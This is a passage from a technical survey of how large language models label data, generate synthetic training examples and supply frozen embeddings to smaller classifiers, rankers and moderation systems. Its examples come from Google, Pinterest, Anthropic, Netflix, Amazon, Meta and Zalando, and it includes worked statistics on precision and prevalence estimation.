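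Copying the verdicts doubled the number of ads with a positive label. The system found about twice as many violations of Google's rules on sexual content as an older model that didn't use a language model, and with better precision. Its success depended heavily on the embeddings used to judge which ads were similar. If two ads look alike but only one breaks the rules, a copied verdict will be wrong for one of them.

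By 2025 Google was also reducing the number of ads that human experts had to label. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes the method. A language model first labels a large set of ads, for instance as clickbait or harmless. Software clusters the ads within each label and finds where clickbait clusters overlap harmless ones. From each overlap it picks pairs of ads that are close together but have different labels, and sends only these to experts. Engineers fine-tune the model on part of the experts' answers, test it on the rest, and repeat the process until the model stops improving.

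This reduced the training data from about 100,000 crowdsourced labels to fewer than 500 expert ones. A 3.25-billion-parameter model's agreement with experts rose from a kappa of 0.36 to 0.56 on an easier task, and from 0.23 to 0.38 on a harder one. Both are still far below the experts' agreement with each other, at 0.81 and 0.78. A 1.8-billion-parameter model performed about the same as before, but with far less data.

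The new examples in this experiment were both harder and better labeled. On the harder task, the crowd workers' agreement with experts was only 0.41, so better labels might account for part of the gain. The test examples also came from the same selection of boundary cases, which probably favored the models that had trained on such cases.

The method fine-tunes language models that can already roughly recognize clickbait. A few hundred examples would be unlikely to teach a small classifier the same task from scratch. In a hybrid system, the method is therefore better suited to improving the teacher model, which could then label millions of examples to train the small classifier.

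### A small model that takes the policy as input

Google's student model has one policy built into its weights. CoPE, a 9-billion-parameter language model from Zentropi, takes the policy as part of each input, so a moderator can change the rules by editing its text.

A small model might ignore the policy and label posts by how offensive they generally look. To prevent this, Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE on policies that contradict one another. One hate speech policy might forbid subtle slights against many groups, while another forbids only violent threats against a few. The same post then appears in the training data with opposite labels, so the model can get both right only by using the text of the policy. The team made roughly 15 to 25 versions of a typical policy.

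Majumdar and colleagues found that Llama Guard, a safety model that Meta trained on a fixed list of harms, lacked this flexibility. It had an F1 of 0.14 on random Bluesky posts, compared with 0.44 for the general model from which Meta made it. Supplying Bluesky's full policy didn't close the gap.

CoPE had an F1 of 91 percent on hate speech and 90 percent on toxic speech, compared with 87 and 75 percent for OpenAI's older GPT-4o. CoPE scored lower on harassment, at 73 percent. The same process labeled these tests and CoPE's training data, which gave CoPE an advantage. On Ethos, a hate speech test from other researchers, both models scored 84 percent. All of the tests were in English.

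CoPE is also a student in a sense, since a tool based on GPT-4 produced most of its training labels. It requires unusually clear policies and is much slower than a conventional classifier. An answer takes up to 0.2 seconds, so a GPU that handled one item at a time would process about 432,000 a day. Batching would raise that number, though hardly to the 100 billion that Google's ad filter handles. A newer version, Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, accepts much longer policies and follows them more closely.

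### When violations are rare

Suppose that 0.1 percent of items break a rule. A labeler has a sensitivity of 95 percent, meaning that it catches 95 percent of violations, and a specificity of 99 percent, meaning that it correctly passes 99 percent of acceptable items. Out of 100,000 items:

| | Labeled a violation | Labeled acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Acceptable items | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

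The labeler marks 1,094 items as violations, but only 95 of them are, so its positive labels are right about 9 percent of the time. Current models aren't much more accurate than this labeler. Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, measured sensitivities of 72 to 98 percent and specificities of 91 to 100 percent on Bluesky posts.

Majumdar and colleagues observed the same effect in practice. On posts that Bluesky had already moderated, most of which were violations, four leading models had a precision of 0.87 or 0.88. On random posts, 2.7 percent of which were violations, their precision fell to between 0.31 and 0.55.

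A student trained on a labeler's verdicts for random posts would therefore be trained on more false violations than real ones. This is one reason to search for likely violations first, as Google did with its graph of ads. A classifier in live use also needs a much lower false-positive rate than the labeler in the example. Google's ad filter blocks only about 1 in 10,000 pairs, so it wrongly blocks at most about 0.01 percent of acceptable ones.

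Rare violations also make it hard to measure how much harmful content users see. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain how Pinterest does this every day. Prevalence is the share of views that go to violating content:

θ = Σ C_j Y_j / Σ C_j

Here C_j is the number of views of item j, and Y_j is 1 if the item breaks the policy and 0 otherwise. A language model labels only a sample of items. Pinterest favors items with many views and a high risk score s_j from its existing safety models, so the chance p_j of drawing an item is roughly proportional to C_j × s_j. A small constant ensures that even an item with a very low score has some chance of selection. The estimate then gives less weight to items that were more likely to be in the sample:

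estimated θ = Σ (C_i Y_i / p_i) / Σ (C_i / p_i)

Both sums run over the sampled items. Because p_i is proportional to C_i × s_i, each item in effect counts for 1/s_i.

For example, suppose 1 percent of views go to items with a risk score of 0.99, and a tenth of those views are of violations. All other items have a score of 0.01 and are acceptable. The true prevalence is 0.1 percent. A sample of 10,000 drawn by views alone would contain about 10 violations. A sample of the same size drawn by Pinterest's method would contain about 5,000 items from each group, including about 500 violations. Each risky item has a weight of 1/0.99, or about 1.01, and each of the others has a weight of 100, so the estimated prevalence is 505 / 505,051, or 0.1 percent.

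In production, this kind of sampling found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. Poor risk scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. In a simulation with much worse scores, the margin of error grew by 63 percent, while the average estimate stayed within 0.3 percent of the true value.

The weighting corrects for how Pinterest chose the sample, but not for wrong labels. In the example above, a labeler with 95 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity would flag about 570 items, 475 of them correctly. But about 50 of the false alarms would be low-risk items, each weighted by 100, so the estimate would rise to 1.09 percent, almost 11 times the true figure.

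If r is the labeler's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate, the measured prevalence θ_L and the true one are related by

θ_L = rθ + f(1 − θ)

which gives the correction

θ = (θ_L − f) / (r − f)

With θ_L = 1.094 percent, r = 95 percent and f = 1 percent, the corrected figure is again 0.1 percent. But when violations are rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in f. A team that estimated f at 0.9 percent instead of 1 percent would get 0.21 percent, about twice the true value.

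Pinterest's engineers therefore choose prompts that minimize false positives while still catching enough violations, and people check a random subset of each day's sample to estimate r and f. The company normally reports the uncorrected figure and applies the correction only when errors are large enough to matter, for instance when f exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. Experts find that most false positives are borderline content, so even an inflated figure reflects something about what users see.

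Dobi and colleagues report that the system can typically detect a change in prevalence of 5 to 6.5 percent from one week to the next, though they keep Pinterest's actual prevalence confidential. For many policies, daily swings come less from sampling error than from shifts in what people post and from unclear cases that the labeler decides inconsistently. To fix the inconsistent decisions, the team has to revise the prompt and have people check the difficult cases, because labeling more items won't help.

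## Generating training examples that never occurred

Searching for rare violations only works if enough of them exist. A large model can also write new examples, both inputs and labels, which researchers call synthetic data. A shop could use them to train a classifier to recognize complaints about a product it hasn't started selling yet.

### The procedure

Suppose an online shop wants a small classifier to detect messages from customers who want to cancel an order. The team first describes the task and the labels to a large model, preferably with a few real messages. *Advances in Pre-trained Language Models for Domain-Specific Text Classification* (2025), a review, reports an earlier experiment in which the macro F1 of RoBERTa, a small language model, was 10.3 percent higher on average when the model generating the training examples was given real ones.

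The team then lists attributes to vary, because a model given the same request many times tends to repeat itself. Five products, four tones, three lengths and four languages make 240 combinations, and 20 messages for each would give 4,800.

Software then removes near-duplicates. One common measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. "Please cancel my order today" and "please cancel my order now" share four of six distinct words, so their similarity is 0.67. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, set the limit at 0.4. They often had to generate 3 to 25 times as much data as they needed, partly because of this filter.

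A model then checks whether each remaining message is in the right language and fits its label. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026) used the generator itself for this check and reviewed some of the results by hand. A different model would probably catch more errors, since the generator may misinterpret a label the same way when checking messages as when writing them.

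Finally, the team mixes the synthetic messages with any real ones it has, trains the classifier, and tests it on real messages only. A test on synthetic messages would partly measure how well the classifier had learned patterns specific to the generator. For the same reason, Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026), in *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?*, removed synthetic documents that nearly copied a real one, including those in the test set.

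### From ZeroGen to mixed training sets

An early version of this method used no real examples at all. Ye, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *ZeroGen*, picked a label y at random and had a language model P write a text x to match:

y ~ Uniform(y_1, …, y_k)

x ~ P(· | prompt for y)

The prompt for a positive movie review was "The movie review in positive sentiment is:" followed by an opening quotation mark. Unlike when labeling a real item, the label comes before the text, so it is correct only if the generated text matches the prompt.

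GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, generated training data for DistilBERT, which has 66 million. After training on 200,000 synthetic reviews, DistilBERT classified 84.3 percent of real reviews correctly, compared with 87.2 percent after training on 25,000 human-written ones. GPT-2 XL classified 80.6 percent correctly when applied to the reviews directly. On the harder task of finding the answer to a question in a passage, training on synthetic data produced 25.5 percent exact matches, compared with 76.3 percent for human data.

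Better generators have not removed this gap. Pecher and colleagues had Llama-3 70B write examples in 11 languages for tasks such as identifying a text's topic. They showed it 10 real examples and had it generate 200 for each label. Up to about 100 training examples, a small multilingual model learned about as well from synthetic data as from human data. Beyond that, human data kept helping while synthetic data helped less and less. At 400 examples, the gap was up to 5 percentage points in English and German, and up to 10 in languages with less training text.

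The small models often did better than Llama-3 70B, on average with as few as 50 synthetic examples. But the comparison probably favored the small models somewhat, because they benefited indirectly from the 10 real examples, while Llama classified without any examples in its prompt.

Synthetic data did much worse than human-written data when Lago and colleagues trained classifiers to sort movie reviews into five grades of sentiment. With equal numbers of training examples, classifiers trained on human-written reviews reached 58.1 percent accuracy, while those trained on synthetic reviews from four different generators reached 38.3 to 43.0 percent. Guessing would give about 20 percent. The review of text classification describes a similar pattern across 10 tasks, with real data always giving better results, narrowly when the labels were fairly objective and by a wide margin when they were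 subjective.

Most companies have at least some real data, so a mixture of real and generated data is the more useful comparison. Yousefiramandi and Cooney trained classifiers to assign 64 technical labels to patents and tested them on 2,051 real patents. They started with only 165 real patents, with two or three examples for most labels. The scores below are for BERT-for-Patents, a small language model specialized in patents, and F1 is calculated from the pooled decisions on all labels.

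| Training data | F1 |
|---|---|
| 165 real patents | 0.120 |
| The same 165 patents, repeated many times | 0.678 |
| Synthetic patents only | 0.290 |
| 20–30% real (with repeats), the rest synthetic | 0.704 |

The last three training sets were the same size. Repeating the real patents (second row) achieved nearly all of the increase in F1 from 0.120 to about 0.70 that came with synthetic data. The first classifier had probably barely begun to learn, because training in batches of 16 for at most 10 passes through the data allowed only about 110 updates to its weights. A newer model, ModernBERT, gained more from the synthetic text itself. Its F1 was 0.354 with repeated patents and 0.622 with the best synthetic set.

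Synthetic data helped less as the amount of real data increased. With 1,409 real patents, the best synthetic data raised the F1 of BERT-for-Patents from 0.637 to 0.793, but with 9,566 it raised F1 only from 0.876 to 0.883.

In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025), performance fell as the synthetic share of a fixed-size training set grew, which seems to contradict the result for mixtures. The results probably differ because the synthetic examples replaced new real examples in that paper, but replaced further copies of the same 165 examples in the patent experiment.

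A generator can also rewrite real examples instead of inventing new ones. In *Modelling and Classifying the Components of a Literature Review* (2025), adding rewritten versions of hand-labeled sentences raised the F1 of SciBERT, a small model for scientific text, from 87.0 to 92.8 percent. Rewriting needs enough originals. The 165 patents yielded only about 400 usable paraphrases, and BERT-for-Patents trained on them had an F1 of zero. With 781 originals, paraphrases gave the best score of any method, 0.763.

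### Searches written from documents

A company may have millions of documents but few recorded searches for most of them. To create training data for a retriever, the company can have a language model read each document and write a search that the document would answer. Amazon did this for playlists. Contrastive training then moves the embeddings of each matching search and document closer together and pushes the embeddings of other documents away from the search.

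The instructions given to the generator have to rule out searches that nobody would type. For *ChEmbed* (2025), an embedding model for chemistry papers, the generator had to write one clear question that a given paragraph answers. It could not write yes-or-no questions or use phrases such as "according to this paragraph". A model from another company wrote the test questions, using paragraphs that ChEmbed had not trained on. This reduces the chance that ChEmbed scores well only because it learned one generator's style. The test still contains no searches from real users.

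Alibaba used the method on a much larger scale for its general-purpose embedding models, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *Qwen3 Embedding*. For each document, software first finds five kinds of people who might be interested in it. A language model with 32 billion parameters picks one of them, a type of question and a level of difficulty. The model then writes a search query from that person's point of view, in a specified language and length.

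This and similar methods for other tasks produced about 150 million pairs for a first stage of training. A second stage used about 7 million labeled pairs and the best 12 million synthetic ones, which the team chose by keeping only pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on their smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters:

| Training data | Multilingual benchmark | Code benchmark |
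|---|---|---|
| Synthetic and labeled | 64.33 | 75.41 |
| No synthetic data | 61.21 | 74.58 |
| Synthetic data only | 58.49 | 66.79 |

Synthetic data added about 3 points on the multilingual benchmark but less than 1 point on code. The model in the last row also skipped the later stages of training, so its low scores don't come from the data alone.

Some generators write the documents too. In *Understanding the Influence of Synthetic Data for Text Embedders* (2025), each example has an instruction, a query, a relevant text and a text that is only superficially relevant (a "hard negative"). Adding such examples raised the average score on a benchmark of 56 datasets.

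A query written from a single passage is often too specific to it. Someone looking for trends in a company's earnings wouldn't know the exact figures in the passage. *Adaptation of Embedding Models to Financial Filings via LLM Distillation* (2025) therefore adds queries that a model writes without seeing a passage. The model gets five existing queries on different subjects and writes five more in the same style. These are probably closer to real questions, but another step has to find the passages that answer them.

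*Self-improving data synthesis can scale embedding-model adaptation across domains and tasks* (2026) addresses the same problem with general rules. A language model uses a few real query-document pairs to describe who writes such queries and why, then lists steps for turning any document into a similar query. The steps can't mention names, dates or facts from the sample documents, so the generator is less likely to copy those details.

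Synthetic text that helps a classifier can still make a retriever worse. When Yousefiramandi and Cooney fine-tuned an embedding model on their synthetic patents, its NDCG@10 fell by 3 to 10 percent. Their test counted two patents as relevant if they shared enough labels, which is a rough substitute for real searches.

### Anthropic's classifiers from written rules

CoPE and gpt-oss-safeguard take a written policy as input each time they judge an item. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the AI company Anthropic instead turns written rules into training examples for classifiers that block dangerous material, such as instructions for making chemical weapons.

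The rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, list classes of content that are allowed or forbidden. For example, they allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Anthropic's model Claude uses these rules to write many user requests and model responses for every class. Software then expands the set by translating them into other languages and rewriting them in other styles.

Anthropic trains one classifier on the requests and another on the responses. The training data covers both sides of each boundary between allowed and forbidden content, because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry might block all chemistry. Anthropic also adds harmless requests from a contractor to reduce such mistakes further. When the rules change, Anthropic can generate new examples without waiting for real ones.

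The 2025 version added 23.7 percent to the cost of running Claude. It raised the share of requests Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points, which would be about 19 of the 5,000 conversations in the sample. The increase in refusals was not statistically significant.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) presents a successor that adds only about 1 percent to the compute required. In a month of live use, it refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. A very small classifier reads Claude's internal activations, the numbers Claude already computes as it writes, and sends only suspicious conversations to a larger classifier. The reduction in compute comes from this two-stage design, so it is not evidence that the training examples improved.

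### How synthetic examples fall short

Low variety is the most common complaint about synthetic data. A language model that always picks the most likely next word writes much the same text every time. Picking at random from more words adds variety but also produces more texts that don't fit their label. Ye and colleagues measured both effects on synthetic movie reviews. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which is lower when texts share fewer short word sequences, and checked the labels with a classifier trained on human data.

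| How the generator picked each word | Self-BLEU | Correct labels | Student's accuracy on real reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| The likeliest word | 0.92 | 99.7% | 74.4% |
| One of the 5 likeliest | 0.59 | 94.5% | 79.5% |
| One of the 40 likeliest | 0.25 | 84.9% | 83.7% |
| From the words that make up 90% of the probability | 0.15 | 82.5% | 83.4% |

The student trained on nearly perfect labels performed worst. Human reviews were both varied and accurately labeled, with a Self-BLEU of 0.30 and 92.4 percent correct labels. When synthetic examples lack variety, the student's score on real data stops rising as the team adds more of them, as in the experiment by Pecher and colleagues. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) examines one remedy, requesting several examples at once so that the generator can make them differ.

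Synthetic examples can also be too easy. Lago and colleagues measured this by recording the probability p_t that a classifier gave to the correct label y at each of T points during training:

confidence(x, y) = (1/T) Σ p_t(y | x)

If the classifier gave "Good film!!!" probabilities of 0.80, 0.97 and 0.99, its confidence would be 0.92. A review that praised the acting but not the plot might get 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60, giving it a confidence of 0.45. Synthetic reviews were mostly easier to learn than human ones. When Lago and colleagues trained only on the third of the human reviews with the highest confidence, accuracy fell only from 58.1 to 56.5 percent. Accuracy fell to between 17.6 and 38.6 percent, depending on the generator, when they used the easiest third of the synthetic reviews. Easy human reviews evidently contained useful information that easy synthetic ones lacked.

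Clear-cut examples can also make a classifier overconfident. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) trained classifiers to sort the reasons that language models give for refusing a request, using synthetic examples that each had exactly one correct reason. On real refusals labeled by people, the classifiers often gave nearly 100 percent probability to a single reason, even though real refusals can have several. A platform that used these probabilities to choose cases for human review would miss many of the doubtful ones.

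A third problem is that the generated text may include the name of its label. If the prompt asks for a patent about "smart diapers", the text will probably contain that phrase, while a real patent might describe an absorbent garment with a moisture sensor. A classifier could learn to rely on the phrase and miss the real patent. Yousefiramandi and Cooney tested for this by replacing all label names with a placeholder in the training and test texts. The F1 of BERT-for-Patents fell from 0.702 to 0.654, so the model relied on the names only to a limited extent.

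Yousefiramandi and Cooney also removed the label names from the generator's instructions, leaving only the example patents as a guide. F1 fell from 0.693 to 0.593, below the 0.678 that the same classifier reached with repeated real patents, so its small advantage from synthetic text depended on naming the labels. They nevertheless conclude that label names don't explain most of the benefit of synthetic data. The names may have helped the generator write more accurate patents or given the classifier phrases to look for, and this test can't separate the two.

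## Frozen embeddings as input to small models

An encoder that supplies embeddings has to process every new item, unlike a model that only writes training examples. Teams often freeze the encoder, which lets many small models use the same stored embeddings.

### From a vector to an answer

The simplest small model is a linear head, which multiplies each number in the embedding by a learned weight and adds up the results:

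score = w · x + b = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_d x_d + b

Here x is the embedding, d is its length, w holds the weights and b is a constant. For a yes-or-no question, the logistic function turns the score into a probability:

p(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

With an embedding of (0.5, −0.2, 0.8), weights of (2, 1, −1) and b = 0.3, the score is 0.3 and the probability is 0.57.

Training adjusts only w and b, so a linear head has d + 1 parameters, or K(d + 1) if it scores K categories. PromptLayer's *snowflake-arctic-embed-m* describes a text encoder from Snowflake that has 109 million parameters and produces vectors of 768 numbers. A head with one output would add 769 parameters, or about one for every 142,000 in the encoder. Training also takes little compute, because the encoder processes each example once and every later pass through the data reuses the saved vectors.

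In a linear head, the weight on each number in the embedding does not depend on the other numbers. A small neural network can learn combinations, for example that dark artwork attracts viewers to thrillers but not to comedies. With one layer of 256 units on the same embedding, it would have about 197,000 parameters, still less than 0.2 percent of the encoder's total.

In a ranker, the embedding is often one input among hundreds. Engineers concatenate it with features such as prices and click counts, and the ranker learns how much weight to give each. The embedding helps only to the extent that it contains information the other inputs lack.

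### FineWeb-Edu

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how a linear head filtered a large part of the public web. FineWeb is a collection of 15 trillion tokens of web text for training language models, and its creators wanted to extract the educational pages. Meta's Llama 3 70B graded 460,000 random pages from 0 to 5, awarding points criterion by criterion. The prompt focused on school-level knowledge because the model might otherwise have favored highly technical pages.

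The team then froze Snowflake's encoder, trained a linear head on 410,000 of these grades, and kept the other 50,000 for testing. Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 GPU hours, or one for every 2.5 billion tokens. The pages with a rounded score of at least 3 make up FineWeb-Edu, which has 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9 percent of the original.

Hugging Face, the company behind FineWeb, distributes the classifier as *fineweb-edu-classifier*, a 438-megabyte file. At four bytes per parameter, that is about 109 million parameters, nearly all of them in the encoder. The head's 769 parameters take up about 3 kilobytes.

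The classifier had an F1 of 0.82 on the decision to keep or discard a page, with Llama's grades counted as correct. It was much worse at predicting the exact grade, with a macro F1 of 0.50 according to *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), which covers the training of an Arabic language model. Confusing a 0 with a 1 did no harm because the filter needed only a single cutoff.

The language models trained on the filtered text provide more independent evidence. After training on 350 billion tokens, a model with 1.71 billion parameters scored 37 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many school and university subjects, compared with 33 percent for the same model trained on unfiltered FineWeb. On ARC, a set of science questions, the score rose from 46 to 57 percent. The filter also favored education and history over business, entertainment and travel, and the resulting models were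 generally worse at predicting ordinary web text and social media posts.

No single dataset has replaced FineWeb-Edu, and the makers of *EngGPT2* (2026) still trained their model on it. Newer filters mostly keep the procedure and change its parts:

- NVIDIA's *NemoCurator FineWeb Mixtral Edu Classifier* learned from the same pages, but with grades from a different language model. The company combined it with other classifiers to build a dataset called Nemotron-CC.
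- For German, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) used a newer Llama model to grade 500,000 documents for coherence and information value as well as educational quality. A separate fine-tuned encoder then learned each of the three scores.
- *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) applied the procedure to encoders that cover many languages. Even a classifier trained only on English labels selected better data than the baseline, presumably because these encoders place similar content close together whatever its language.

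### What training the encoder adds

Freezing the encoder usually lowers accuracy somewhat. The classifier in *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), which grades single lines of web text, did better in preliminary tests when the encoder was trained along with the head. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients* (2026) compares the two approaches on standard text classification tasks.

| Task | Linear head on a frozen encoder | Whole encoder trained | Difference |
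|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of movie reviews (SST-2) | 87.9 | 94.2 | 6.3 |
| Sentiment of customer reviews (CR) | 87.5 | 93.4 | 5.9 |
| Type of question (TREC-6) | 93.4 | 96.6 | 3.2 |
| News topic (AG News) | 91.1 | 92.9 | 1.8 |
| News topic (BBC News) | 97.4 | 97.7 | 0.3 |

Freezing the embeddings reduced performance only slightly on topic identification but much more on sentiment classification. A review that praises a film's ending and one that mocks it share a topic and many words, so a general encoder may well give them similar embeddings.

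But the encoder still contained the information about sentiment. On the movie reviews, a linear head combined with a prompt scored 92.1. Classifiers that a language model wrote for the same frozen encoder scored 95.3, higher than full training. A team with disappointing results from a linear head could try other ways of using the frozen encoder before retraining it.

### Netflix's three ways to connect a shared model

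Netflix has separate models for choosing rows, ordering titles and many other tasks, and each used to derive its own features from the same viewing histories. *One model to rule recommendations* (Feng, 2025) describes a domain foundation model that now learns from these histories once for all the task models. Its inputs are events, such as plays, each with its time, device, title and duration, much as a language model's inputs are words. It grew from roughly 10 million to a billion parameters in about two years. Feng says recommendations kept improving but gives no figures.

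Other teams at Netflix can use the model in three ways.

| Method | What the downstream team gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stored embeddings | Vectors for members and titles, from a shared store | Vectors are only as recent as the last refresh |
| Subgraph | The pretrained network, placed inside the team's own network | The large model has to run within the small model's time limit |
| Fine-tuning | A copy of the model, trained further for one task | The team has another large model to maintain, and may have to distill it |

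Stored embeddings connect the two models most loosely. A team only has to look them up, and Netflix's analysts use them too. Fine-tuning connects them most tightly. *GenRec* (2026) describes a Netflix ranker that starts as an open-source language model, learns about the company's titles and members, and then trains further on ranking. The first training stage aims for the most capable model, with less regard to serving cost, while the second has to produce one cheap enough for live traffic. The resulting language model does the ranking itself, so it falls outside the definition of a hybrid stack.

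Kong, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix*, report what stored embeddings added in one case. Netflix shows different members different artwork for the same title. Its older models knew each image only by an arbitrary ID, so they could say little about a new one. The engineers added vectors from CLIP, OpenAI's general-purpose model of images and text. A small network (MLP) merges the CLIP vector of image a with a vector learned for its ID:

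h_a = MLP([e_ID(a); e_CLIP(a)])

The semicolon means the two vectors are joined end to end. The image's score is then the dot product of h_a and a vector for the member.

In Netflix's live tests, CLIP vectors helped only when the company also merged its five artwork models, one per format, into a single model. Adding the vectors to the five separate models changed the main metric by −0.03 percent, and merging the models without CLIP changed it by +0.02 percent. Neither change was statistically significant. Doing both raised the metric by 0.127 percent. According to Kong and colleagues, the models for rare formats had too few examples to learn how the CLIP vectors related to members' tastes, whereas the merged model could learn this from the common formats.

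The gain was larger when Netflix redesigned its television home screen, which suddenly made a previously rare format the main one. Over that month, the merged model with CLIP raised the same metric by 0.233 percent and viewing hours by 0.184 percent.

Netflix encodes each image with CLIP when the image arrives, not while a member waits. A daily job then chooses artwork for the roughly 500 titles each member is most likely to see. Because CLIP places text and images in the same embedding space, the engineers could also compare a member's search query with the artwork without training anything new. The comparison raised the playthrough rate in search by 0.36 percent.

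### MediaFM

Netflix also selects short video previews for each member. Its first content-based method, SeqCLIP, encoded sample frames and averaged the vectors, which left out sound and dialogue. Its replacement, MediaFM, is a domain foundation model built on general encoders. It splits a title into shots and represents each shot with 2,304 numbers from separate image, audio and text encoders. A network similar to BERT learns to predict hidden shots from the shots around them, so each shot's vector also reflects its place in the story. The ranker takes the average of a preview's shot vectors as input.

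Netflix uses a linear head to compare embeddings with little compute. The head receives only a preview's embedding and predicts whether that preview would be the most popular one for its title if Netflix showed all the title's previews equally often. The table shows how the two embeddings did on this test and in the full system.

| Embedding | Linear head's accuracy above chance | Offline gain over IDs alone | Live gain in streaming |
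|---|---|---|---|
| SeqCLIP | 18.75 points | 0.332% | 0.187% |
| MediaFM | 25.90 points | 0.380% | 0.193% |

Both embeddings clearly beat IDs alone in the live test, but they differed from each other by only 0.006 percentage points. Kong and colleagues don't report whether that difference was statistically significant. They suggest that the images are enough for many previews and that sound helps mainly with the harder ones.

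They also say that the linear head has never rejected an embedding that would have won a live test. The evidence is weak because only the two best embeddings went through the full evaluation.

### Amazon Music's retrieval vector

*End-to-End User and Item Embeddings* (Rauch, Bellini and colleagues, 2026) describes a retrieval model at Amazon Music that summarized a user's listening history to pick candidate songs. The ranker received this model's user embedding as an extra input. The model's weights were frozen, but it ran again at every request, so the embedding changed with each new play.

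In a live test, plays of at least 30 seconds rose by 0.50 percent and listening hours by 0.16 percent. Users with a medium-length history gained the most. Even users with no history gained 0.38 percent, apparently because the model had learned a useful default for them.

Rauch and colleagues then tested offline whether the embedding could replace three handmade features: a user's affinity for a genre, for an artist and for recent releases. They trained rankers with and without these features and estimated how many successful plays each would produce.

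| Ranker | All features | Without the three features | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the embedding | 1.083 | 1.039 | 4.1% |
| With the embedding | 1.101 | 1.092 | 0.8% |

The embedding evidently contained most of the information in the three features. The ranker with the embedding but without those features scored slightly higher than the old ranker, which had all three, though the margins of error just touch. Amazon could probably drop the features without falling below its earlier performance, but it would lose part of the gain from adding the embedding.

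Freezing worked less well at Pinterest than at Amazon. In *Multi-Faceted Large Embedding Tables for Pinterest Ads Ranking* (2025), pretrained embeddings lowered a ranker's AUC by 0.01 percent when frozen and raised it by 0.09 percent when fine-tuned. Pinterest's table stores a learned vector for each ID, while Amazon's model computes a new vector from the latest plays. That may partly explain the different results, but the companies also used different tasks and measures.

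### Meta's embedding for each user and item

*Realizing Scaling Laws in Recommender Systems* (Li, Course and colleagues, 2025) describes a large foundation model at Meta that takes a user's history together with one candidate item and produces an embedding for that pair. Smaller models, called experts, use this embedding as an input and make the final predictions for each part of Meta's apps. A user embedding, by contrast, has to summarize everything about a person because the system computes it before it has a specific item to score.

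Li and colleagues measured error by normalized entropy, which divides a model's average log loss by the loss from always predicting the overall rate r:

NE = −(1/N) Σ [y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)] / −[r log r + (1 − r) log(1 − r)]

Here p_i is the predicted probability for example i, and y_i is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. If users like 5 percent of videos, a model that always predicts 5 percent has an NE of 1, and better models score lower. Meta treats a change of 0.05 percent as significant. The table shows the change in NE from adding each kind of embedding to a production model.

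| Embedding added | Likes | Shares | Viewing time | Videos finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User embedding | −0.64% | −1.15% | −0.81% | −0.78% |
| User-item embedding | −2.13% | −3.02% | −2.97% | −2.96% |
| Both | −2.14% | −3.15% | −2.98% | −2.97% |

Suppose someone mostly watches football but has saved a few videos about baking bread. A general summary of that user might barely reflect the baking, but a model that receives the history along with a new baking video can give more weight to the few relevant events. The user embedding did worse even though it had 32 times as many numbers as the user-item embedding. But it was several hours old, while the user-item model updated every few minutes, which may explain part of the difference.

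The drawback is that Meta can't store these embeddings in advance for every pair of user and video, because a million of each would make a trillion pairs. The foundation model therefore has to run on hundreds of candidates during each request.

The experts use 20 to 40 percent of the computation of the models they replaced. Those models had to learn long-term interests, while an expert gets them from the embedding and processes only recent activity and details specific to its part of the app. These percentages exclude the foundation model, which took 160 or 512 GPUs to train, depending on its size. If four older models each used 100 units of computation, four experts would use 80 to 160 in total, so the new design would use less computation overall as long as the foundation model used less than 240 to 320 units. Sharing the foundation model among more experts would increase the saving.

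Li and colleagues' foundation model is a domain foundation model, although they call it general-purpose. It learned mainly from behavior logs, such as likes, shares and finished videos, and language models contributed only some of the information about items. It is frozen only with respect to the experts, whose training never changes its weights, and it continues to learn from new behavior.

In one part of the app, the foundation model's embeddings reduced error by 0.40 to 0.60 percent on four tasks it had not been trained on. When Meta enlarged the foundation model, 64 to 100 percent of the improvement carried over to the experts. In live tests, the experts also did better than the foundation model serving users directly, though Li and colleagues don't say by how much.

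### Lost details and old vectors

A head can't recover what its encoder discarded. If the encoder f gives items a and b the same vector, every head g will give them the same answer:

if f(a) = f(b), then g(f(a)) = g(f(b))

More training data for the head can't change this. The online fashion retailer Zalando ran into a milder form of the problem, as Dzhoha and Malykh (2026), in *Long-Term Embeddings for Balanced Personalization*, explain. Zalando's ranker uses the last 60 days of a customer's activity. To add older preferences, the engineers averaged the frozen CLIP vectors of the products that the customer had interacted with during the rest of the past year:

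l_u = (1/N) Σ e_i

CLIP encoded the product images and descriptions, which show style and category well but reveal little about how much a customer cares about price or quality. Two plain black T-shirts might get nearly the same vector even if one costs five times as much.

Zalando's remedy was to train a network that compresses a customer's history into a vector z, then reconstructs the products from z using a fixed table E of CLIP vectors: scores = z Eᵀ. The network can learn from behavior which products are most informative about a customer, while the fixed table keeps z in the same space as the plain average. In offline tests, this improved the ranking score by 2.1 percent over the average. Zalando has not yet tested it live.

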